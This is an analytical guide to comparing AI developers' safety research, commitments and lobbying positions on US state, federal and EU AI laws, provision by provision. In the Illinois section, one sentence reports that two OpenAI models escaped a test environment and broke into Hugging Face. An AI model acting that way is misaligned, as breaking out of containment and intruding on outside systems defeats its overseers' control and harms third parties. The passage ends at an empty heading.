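# AI developers' safety research, their public commitments and their positions on regulation: how to assess them together

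## What is being compared: research, commitments and positions on regulation

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, affect AI safety in at least three ways that outsiders can study. They fund safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce the harm AI systems could do. They publish commitments about how they will test and release their models. They also try to shape the laws that would regulate them, and several companies that do a good deal of safety research have opposed some of those laws. Without first examining the research, commitments and positions on regulation separately, it is hard to say whether this opposition is hypocrisy or ordinary disagreement about how to write a law.

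OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, illustrates the difficulty. In May 2023 a US senator asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, which rules he would impose on AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused AI's leading companies of wanting regulation only "until someone tries to regulate them".

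Neither event shows conclusively what OpenAI wanted. Altman told the senators that he had future systems in mind for licensing, not the models of 2023, and there was no specific bill for him to accept or reject. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was also milder than his spoken remarks. In it he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements", and having to register a model is a far lighter requirement than needing permission to release it.

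The 2024 letter is no clearer. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models because national security was at stake. A company could have written that because it sincerely wanted a federal licence, or because it wanted no binding rule at all and expected Congress to do nothing. Lovely pointed out at the time that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation. *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (Silicon Republic, 2024) quotes the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replying that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He overstated slightly, since OpenAI did object to California's attorney general and a new state board enforcing safety plans for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But that objection was about who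 would enforce the duties, and it didn't show whether OpenAI would accept the same duties in a federal law.

OpenAI's position kept changing afterwards. In May 2025, Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his appeal two years earlier. In September 2026, Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan Senate talks on an AI bill (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*), and CBS News reported that a top executive had endorsed compulsory third-party reviews (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Any claim about what a company wants from government needs to specify a date and a provision.

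### Research, commitments and positions

Safety research comes mostly from a company's own staff, sometimes with academics or outside testers. Other people can check it only as far as the company publishes its methods and lets them use the model, and companies often do little of either. Altman testified that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. OpenAI had written the policy that defined "disallowed", and the figure came from its own report on the model. Altman also said OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release. Such work takes real effort, but some of it also makes a product easier to sell, so not all of it is a sacrifice for safety. A company cannot take back a finding once others have read it, but it can close the research team or stop publishing at any time.

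A public commitment is a company's published promise about its own conduct. Management writes it, alone or in negotiation with governments, as when 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Few people can see whether the company keeps the promise, because the tests and release decisions happen inside the company. Keeping a promise may also cost far more than making it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave up sales by withholding a model named Mythos from the public. Only vetted organisations received it, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as consistent with the Seoul pledge to hold back models that pose unacceptable risks. A company can usually rewrite a commitment on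 its own, unless a law or contract binds it.

A regulatory position is what a company supports, opposes or asks to change in a particular legal provision on a particular date. Executives, lawyers and lobbyists produce it, and trade associations often argue for it on behalf of their member companies. Letters and testimony are easy to check. Private drafts are much harder to check, although some leak. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive over a leaked draft in October 2026. A company gives up little by supporting regulation while no bill exists, and more once lawmakers have a text that could pass. It can easily reverse its position by testifying differently next time, but the effects are harder to reverse. If a company helps to defeat a bill and later changes its mind, the legislature still has to begin again.

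Because of these differences, evidence from one record does not carry the same weight as evidence from another. An expensive act that a company cannot easily undo, such as holding back a finished model, is stronger evidence of its priorities than a paragraph of testimony about a law that has not yet been drafted.

### Kinds of oversight

Laws and bills differ in how tightly they would constrain a developer. One of the lighter requirements is to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company chooses most of the content. Incident reporting is slightly stricter, because the company must tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, generally allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Whistleblower protection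 forbids a company to punish employees who take their concerns to the government. It usefully complements frameworks and incident reports, which contain only what management puts in them, but legislators sometimes leave it out. According to CSIS, New York removed it from its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The advocacy group ARI complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that a 2026 federal bill gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

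In a required audit, an outside organisation examines the developer's safety practices. Illinois lawmakers approved a bill that makes these audits compulsory. California and New York dropped similar clauses from earlier drafts, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside auditor. An auditor might test a model for dangerous capabilities, or might check only that the company followed its own written procedure.

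Under legal liability, people harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, and a court decides whether the developer is responsible. The prospect of paying damages should make developers more careful beforehand. A liability shield weakens that incentive by protecting the developer from responsibility for some harms.

A regulator that can order corrections does not have to wait for a lawsuit. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall an AI-enabled medical device, require new labelling or withdraw the device's authorisation. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six existing ways of governing AI and rated the agency's accountability arrangements "strong", partly because of those powers.

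Requiring approval before release is the strictest regulatory tool. Under a licence of the kind Altman described, the developer must wait until an agency approves the model. Senate negotiators were drafting something close to this in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. If that power is a veto rather than a licence, the developer can release a model unless officials block it, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how early officials see the model.

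This order is approximate, because a large damages award can hurt a company more than a mild correction order, and an approval regime with lax tests may constrain it less than either. The lighter tools have been more likely to become law, though. CSIS found that state bills tended to lose their most disputed clauses as they advanced, including SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and a New York clause that would have barred the release of high-risk models.

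### Preemption

Preemption determines which government makes the rules, so it does not belong on that scale. A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same matter. Floor preemption is narrower: the federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden for three years state laws on developing AI models, but not those on how people use them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the overridden laws would include a California law that requires model developers of every size to post summaries of their training data. The draft would have kept transparency duties only for frontier developers.

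Whether preemption tightens or loosens oversight depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation without federal safety rules for frontier models. The Senate draft of September 2026 would also override state AI laws, but it would add a federal power to block a release. A company's support for that draft would not be enough to show whether it wants strong federal powers or wants to avoid state regulation.

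### Why "for or against regulation" is too coarse

Seven companies come up most often in these debates:

- OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude and presents itself as especially careful about safety.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models; Google itself usually speaks on legislation.
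- Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download.
- Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud services, has invested heavily in OpenAI and also trains models of its own.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes Grok.
- Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer and publishes the weights of many of its models.

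Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five of them.

| Company | Government power over release | Outside audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block dangerous ones | Yes, with measures such as random assignment of auditors | Opposes preemption unless the federal law at least matches its own proposal |
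| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; silent on whether it could halt a release | Yes, as something every state law should require | A bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yes, yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator that licenses models and data centres | As part of licensing | Its president has criticised the current patchwork |
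| Meta | Rejects review before release; offers the government partly trained models and staff | Not mentioned | None recorded |

These companies do not fit on a single scale from "for" to "against" regulation. Google accepts yearly audits but avoids giving officials discretion to block a model. Meta rejects review before release but offers the government access during training, which is earlier than most proposals would require. Microsoft's licensing proposal looks demanding, but it dates from 2023, and OpenAI's example suggests that it may no longer reflect Microsoft's position.

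Suppose a company supports a duty to report incidents, opposes a clause that would let victims sue it, and asks Congress to override every state AI law. These requests are consistent, because reports cost little, lawsuits may be ruinous, and one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. A newspaper could truthfully call the company a supporter or an opponent of regulation, depending on which request it reported. Anthropic took nearly the opposite position on liability in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. According to Lovely, it asked the state to drop much of the enforcement that would come before any harm, and to make developers share liability if a poor safety plan led to a catastrophe.

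Developers that support audits in general can still disagree about a specific requirement. The Information's article *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported one such disagreement, over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI and Google both favour outside audits in their policy statements, so the frequency and scope of audits may matter as much to them as the principle.

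### Invited review and oversight a company cannot refuse

Much of the outside checking that developers cite happens at their own invitation. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to run a preliminary test of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Altman told the Senate this was a sign that OpenAI valued independent validation. The test may well have been useful, but OpenAI could have declined to hold it, and no law required the company to act on the result.

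Government involvement alone does not change this. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. A presidential order that June set up a voluntary framework for early government access to models.

Rost uses a test from political theory, under which holding someone to account requires information about their conduct, a competent body that can demand a justification, and the power to impose consequences. Invited review can provide much of the information and perhaps some of the debate over justification, but the only consequence it can impose is embarrassment, and only if the reviewer is free to publish. External oversight in the full sense means checking by a body that the company does not control and whose access or findings it cannot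 simply refuse.

The Mythos decision shows why the difference matters even when a company behaves well. CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold the model back, and that another company might have released it for commercial reasons. Federal officials did restrict Mythos two months later, but through an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens. The directive did not settle what any government could do about a model too dangerous for general release in its own country.

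Some arrangements fall in between. A law can require an audit but let the developer choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the developer. Anthropic proposes assigning auditors at random, which would reduce that incentive. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it if the model resembles an existing safe one or if the developer cannot find a suitable expert. When a company points to outside scrutiny of its models, it helps to know who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer could see and publish, and what would have happened if the company had refused.

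## Establishing a company's position on a law, provision by provision

Legislators rewrite a bill many times before they vote on it, and a company can like one clause and oppose the next. A claim such as "OpenAI opposed SB 1047" therefore has to refer to a particular version of the bill. To check the claim, an assessor can take the bill as it read on a given date and split it into provisions: which developers it covers, what they must publish, who inspects them, who can punish them and at what point, who can sue, and which other laws the bill overrides. For each provision, the assessor records what the company said, in which document, how firmly, and what change it asked for, then checks whether the company supported the amended text. A company that asks for amendments, gets most of them and still opposes the bill probably had another objection all along.

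The best evidence of a company's position is a signed letter, written testimony or a position registered with a legislature, because someone with authority to speak for the company chose the exact words on a known date. A spokesperson's statement to a reporter is the next best. It also comes from the company, but it is short, the reporter decides how much of it to print, and it seldom addresses a particular clause.

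Press accounts of private lobbying rank last because they leave an outsider least sure that the company took the position at all. In April 2026, for example, Gizmodo relayed a Wired report that Anthropic was lobbying against an Illinois bill, but Gizmodo's readers could not see what Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for. Such accounts may well be true. The ranking also doesn't measure sincerity, and what a company says in private may reveal more than a letter it wrote for publication.

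### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good first case because the companies put so much in writing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* summarises the bill as it stood in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further), if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

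The bill would have required developers of such models to publish a safety and security protocol, undergo an outside audit every year from 2026, file statements of compliance and report safety incidents. If a model caused harm, the developer's liability would have depended partly on how good its protocol was. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

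Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta registered "Concerns". These labels apply to the whole bill, so they don't show which clauses either company minded most. Both companies wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener. Meta warned that the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, reports that Meta objected especially to risk assessments before release and to licensing, although the bill did not set up a licence.

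In August 2024, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed the bill as a whole in a post on X, without asking for any changes. The post is good evidence of his own view at the time, but weaker evidence of xAI's position.

OpenAI marked its letter "OPPOSE" and requested no amendment. It objected specifically to state bodies enforcing safety plans, but most of its case applied equally to every clause, because it argued that states should not regulate frontier models, only narrower subjects such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI also listed the federal bills it supported. One would give congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, and the others would widen access to research resources and pay for education. As OpenAI described them, none would place a safety duty on developers.

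Secondary accounts can obscure which provisions a company opposes. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI argued that third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. OpenAI may have said so elsewhere, but it doesn't object to either in the letter.

Anthropic's letter has the same date, 21 August, and is far more useful for this purpose. Several weeks earlier the company had filed a "Support if Amended" letter, and Anthropic (2024) judged the new text to be about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. Its views on the separate provisions were roughly these:

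- It welcomed the duty to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Nothing at the time stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.
- It welcomed the liability clause, because a developer with a poor protocol would have more to fear in court.
- It had objected to a proposed Frontier Model Division, a state body that would have issued prescriptive guidance with enforcement before any harm occurred. Legislators removed the division.
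- It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm.
- On audits it was undecided. A state agency could now set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including its language about "reasonable care". Anthropic thought this might produce a good auditing profession or might distract auditors from safety.
- Legislators had not acted on its complaints about identity checks by cloud providers, short deadlines for incident reports and whistleblower protections that it considered open to abuse.

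Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added in the next sentence that it was not certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) and The Decoder both reported this as support with reservations, while some people who track company lobbying recorded Anthropic as neutral on the final bill.

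The most accurate entry for the letter to Governor Newsom is "net positive assessment, no request to sign", with the clauses listed beneath it. If only one label will fit, "leaning in favour" is closer than "support" or "neutral". Dario Amodei, the chief executive who signed the letter, told Newsom shortly before the governor had to decide that the bill probably did more good than harm. Amodei must have known that this would help the bill, but he never asked Newsom to sign it. He offered the letter to inform the decision and discussed what the state should do if the bill became law. Someone who thinks a bill is slightly better than nothing may even prefer a veto, in the hope of a better bill the next year.

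In an open letter at the time, described by The Decoder, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo praised Anthropic's letter for naming its concerns and proposing changes, and accused OpenAI of using scare tactics in its own. The contrast is fair, but specific requests can also weaken a bill. Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm occurs, and the amended bill had much less of it. Whether that was a concession to industry or an improvement depends on how much one trusts a new state agency to write good rules in an immature field.

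Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic also thought that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle national security risks. It differed from OpenAI in expecting that Congress would not act in time. That forecast has held up fairly well. In September 2026, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

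### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) traces it to a June 2025 report on frontier AI that he had called for. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a safety framework and describe how they protect their models from theft. SB 53 does not require the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have imposed, and it does not tie a developer's liability for harm to the quality of its safety plan.

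Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while stating that it would prefer a federal framework. The Future of Life Institute read this preference as a departure from the company's earlier opposition to preemption. It need not be one, because a company can want Congress to write the rule and still object to Congress cancelling state rules before writing a replacement.

The Institute recorded no public stance for Meta, but after the bill passed the legislature, Meta called it a step in the right direction that left room for improvement. For Google, the Institute could cite only opposition from TechNet, a trade association that represents the company, and not a statement from Google itself.

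OpenAI's position is harder to classify. The Institute lists it as having no public stance on SB 53, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, states that it lobbied against the bill. The main document is *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025 from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane never names SB 53 or writes that OpenAI opposes anything. He refers only to requirements "being contemplated in California".

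However, Lehane specifically asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it was already working with the federal testing centre. Under Lehane's proposal, it would have satisfied California's requirements without doing anything more.

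This would have left the bill with no force over a company in OpenAI's position. A developer can sign a code and then break it, and California would have had no way to check. The federal testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer can leave them. The duties also differ, since SB 53 requires developers to publish certain safety documents outright, while the Code requires publication only where necessary.

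No company wants to file the same information with three governments, and a state can sensibly accept a federal or European filing in place of its own. But Lehane asked California to accept a signature. If he had wanted only to avoid duplicate filings, he would have asked it to accept compliance with an equivalent duty.

So the letter amounts to opposition in substance, though not in form. OpenAI labels its letters when it wants to go on record. It marked its SB 1047 letter "OPPOSE", and a year after the Lehane letter OpenAI (2026) marked one to Newsom on children's use of chatbots "SUPPORT". It probably left the label off the 2025 letter deliberately. The fair entry for SB 53 is "no declared position; asked for a substitute that would have removed most of its force", and a critic who writes that OpenAI "opposed SB 53" should add that this is an inference.

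Quotations from this episode also need care. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to the letter a sentence about large firms' ability to absorb compliance costs, and the Future of Life Institute attributes to it a complaint about a "patchwork of state rules". Neither is in the letter Lehane signed, although he does write that larger companies are better placed to bear such requirements. The patchwork line comes from the post OpenAI (2025) published with the letter the next day.

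Companies' positions on New York's RAISE Act are less well documented. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta opposed the bill through three affiliated groups and that an industry group with ties to Google also opposed it. The institute lists no position for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, although Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the bill.

Anyone who cites a company's view of the RAISE Act also has to specify which version, because a company could have disliked the original bill and accepted the later one without changing its mind. The original bill required outside audits. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace the bill's text with the wording of SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York law as "overhauled" and groups it with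 California's.

### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law

OpenAI gave two accounts of its position on an Illinois bill, SB 3444, within about a month. State senator Bill Cunningham had introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. According to the news site PPC Land, the bill's central provision would shield frontier developers from liability if their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or property damage on the scale of $1 billion, unless the developers had acted intentionally or recklessly.

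Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that the shield would have applied even where a model helped someone create or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no way to enforce it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low".

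OpenAI testified for the bill in April. A spokesperson told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

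By May OpenAI had changed its account. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quoted written testimony in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, a silence some people took as an endorsement.

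Niedermeyer's phrase "do not support" is in the present tense, so it leaves open whether OpenAI supported the shield earlier. "Silent" describes what OpenAI's witnesses said, which may differ from what the company wanted. Silence about a side clause in a long bill means very little, but it is harder to treat as neutral when the clause is the main point of a bill that the company has testified for. Cunningham had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. This suggests that the company had a hand in the bill, but it doesn't show who wrote the shield. The record should therefore have two dated entries: in April OpenAI supported the bill and made no statement on the shield, and in May it did not support the shield.

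During the same period of testimony, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a stronger bill that had begun the year as SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must do so, and the audits begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins report that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

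*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether a developer complies with its own framework. A developer with a modest framework could pass easily. Even so, Transformer believed this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill.

The bill changed before it passed. When Munis described SB 3261 in April, Anthropic already supported it, and the text also required child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the bill that passed as narrowly focused on the most severe harms. Only the attorney general can enforce that version, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The version OpenAI endorsed therefore appears to have carried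 much less liability than the one Anthropic first backed.

SB 315 also contains a more careful version of what Lehane had asked of California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a clause that lets a state agency, in consultation with the attorney general, designate federal requirements. A developer that complies with those requirements will satisfy the matching parts of the Illinois law. Because the agency chooses the requirements and developers must comply with them to qualify, the clause removes the main defect of the 2025 proposal while still sparing companies duplicate work.

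In August 2026 OpenAI went further and publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity during development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the request names the provisions to add, it is better evidence of OpenAI's position than general praise for safety legislation would be.

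A company's statements about its past deserve more suspicion. In April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Munis that the company had collaborated with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for breaking them. Its staff may have helped with drafting in private, but in the letter it published while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI asked California to let it comply by other means. When a later description conflicts with a document from the time, the entry for that date should follow the document.

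### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Much of the European lobbying over the AI Act concerned whether the law should place duties on general-purpose models themselves or only on companies that put them to risky uses. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google likewise wanted regulation to target downstream applications. Meta opposed strict duties on general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source systems. Mistral pressed a similar case with the French government. The Institute has no entry for Anthropic and found no public stance from xAI.

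This evidence shows that several of the companies tried to remove the part of the Act that would have affected them most. They did not succeed, and the final law includes duties for developers of general-purpose models. The evidence does not show that the companies opposed the Act as a whole, and they generally avoided saying in public that they did.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives those developers a detailed way to meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to its models in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is meant for the most capable models, and not those on transparency and copyright. A table with a single yes-or-no column for "signed the Code" would misreport xAI's position with either answer.

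Signing the Code is also weak evidence of enthusiasm for the Act. A company that sells AI in Europe has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs, and the Code offers a clearer way to comply than the Act alone. OpenAI could sign the Code in 2025 without having changed its view of what the Act should have contained in 2023.

### Preemption and the federal bills

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed efforts to impose such a moratorium, and Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI and Meta as supporters of federal preemption that year. It records that Google called for federal leadership on certain issues and warned about state rules, and it found no stance from xAI.

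Those entries are about preemption in general, so they don't establish that OpenAI, Meta or Google wanted this particular moratorium. A company can favour one national standard and still think it a mistake to give up state laws without getting anything in return. Recording a company as a supporter of the moratorium would require a statement about the moratorium itself.

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. An order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the question of overriding those laws returned to Congress. Trahan and Obernolte's draft with the three-year override, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill to 23 July and describes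 duties that increase with the developer's size.

Under the bill, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the government could also suspend a model's development or deployment if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. That makes the bill much stricter than any of the state laws, which rely mainly on disclosure and penalties.

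The preemption clause changed with each version. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, presents the July bill as narrower than the June draft. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted to ensure that state laws stayed in force until their federal replacements were ready. A November 2026 revision switched to floor preemption. A company that praised "the Obernolte–Trahan framework" in June would have been endorsing a three-year suspension of state laws on model development, whereas the same praise after the November revision would have meant support for leaving the stricter state laws in force.

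Trahan's office quotes ten statements praising the bill, none of them from an AI developer. This doesn't show that developers oppose it, because a sponsor chooses which statements to quote on such a page and companies often comment elsewhere. OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, and Anthropic has stated a condition for accepting preemption. These views help predict what the two companies would say about the audit and preemption clauses, but neither is a position on H.R. 9925 as a whole.

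### Did the companies move, or did the bills?

Comparing what a company said about the same provision at two dates shows whether it has changed its mind. Changes in the bills explain much of Anthropic's apparent shift from hesitation over SB 1047 to endorsement of SB 53 and then of an Illinois audit law. In 2024 the company complained about short deadlines for incident reports. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours at the time, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Anthropic had also worried about auditors who would judge "reasonable care" under binding state rules, whereas the Illinois auditors check a developer against its own framework. Its position on liability was much the same in 2024, when it welcomed the liability clause in SB 1047, as in 2026, when it opposed the liability shield.

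Meta's response to SB 53 was milder, but the bill was also much milder. There is too little evidence to tell whether Google's position changed.

In 2024 OpenAI held that regulating frontier safety was a federal matter, but by May 2026 it was endorsing a state law with audits. MultiState reports that OpenAI described the matching state laws as a basis for a national standard, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism". SB 315 requires more than SB 53 did, so a weaker bill cannot explain the change. OpenAI's reversal on the liability shield took only weeks and concerned the same bill.

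Circumstances had changed too. Once California and New York had nearly identical laws, a third with similar wording added fairly little burden for a company, and Congress had still passed nothing. OpenAI told Munis that it would keep working with states in the absence of federal legislation and hoped their laws would inform a national framework. It may therefore still have preferred one national rule but changed its view of how to get there. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, offered two other explanations: that OpenAI had come to appreciate the stakes, or that Lehane was "simply reading the room". The letters and testimony are consistent with all three explanations.

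The table gives each company's own position with its date. It leaves out positions that only a trade association took. A blank means the company's position is unknown, not that the company is neutral.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as a whole | Net positive, no request to sign (Aug 2024) | Opposed (Aug 2024) | Oppose unless amended (2024) | "Concerns" (2024) | Musk in favour (Aug 2024) |
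| SB 1047: published safety plan | For (Aug 2024) | Supported the aim, opposed a state rule (Aug 2024) | | | |
| SB 1047: enforcement before harm | Wanted less (Aug 2024) | Objected to state enforcers (Aug 2024) | | | |
| SB 1047: liability tied to the plan | For (Aug 2024) | | | | |
| SB 53: transparency duties | Endorsed (Sept 2025) | Sought substitute compliance (Aug 2025); asked for stronger duties (Aug 2026) | | Qualified praise (Sept 2025) | |
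| RAISE Act, original version | Policy head critical (2025) | | | | |
| SB 3444: liability shield | Opposed (Apr 2026) | Backed the bill (Apr 2026); "do not support" the shield (May 2026) | | | |
| SB 315: yearly audits | Endorsed (May 2026) | Endorsed (May 2026) | | | |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed (2025) | Signed (2025) | Signed (2025) | Refused (2025) | Safety chapter only (2025) |
| Federal preemption in general | Opposed (2025); only if the federal law matches its proposal (2026) | For (2025) | Wanted federal leadership (2025) | For (2025) | |
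| Executive order on state laws, Dec 2025 | | | | | |
| FRONTIER Act, July and Nov 2026 | | | | | |

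## Tracing lobbying, trade associations and election spending

A company with a blank entry in that table may still have lobbied legislators or let a trade association write the letter, and its executives may have paid for election advertising. These activities also leave records, but each kind of record omits something an outsider would want to know.

### What lobbying disclosures contain

A company that lobbies Congress or federal agencies has to file a report every quarter. The report gives the total spent, the subjects (often with bill numbers) and the parts of government the lobbyists contacted. The company does not have to state how much it spent on each bill or which side its lobbyists took. If a filing lists the FRONTIER Act, the company could have asked Congress to pass it, reject it or change one definition.

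The list of subjects a company lobbied on can keep readers from assuming that all its lobbying money went toward rules for frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta's lobbyists worked in the second quarter of 2026 on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. These lists don't show how much either company spent on rules for frontier models, which may have been a small share of Meta's total.

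Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that the number of organisations lobbying Washington on AI had nearly tripled in a year, to 451 in 2023, but that the amount they spent on AI was unknown. Henshall also reported that companies that sounded cooperative in public tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Lobbying disclosures can't be used to check this, because they leave out what the lobbyists asked for.

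State records are sometimes more useful because they show positions on bills. Iowa requires lobbyists to declare whether their clients are for a bill, against it or undecided, and Illinois lets people register as supporters or opponents before a committee hearing. Each position still applies to the whole bill, as Google's did on SB 1047.

### The latest lobbying figures

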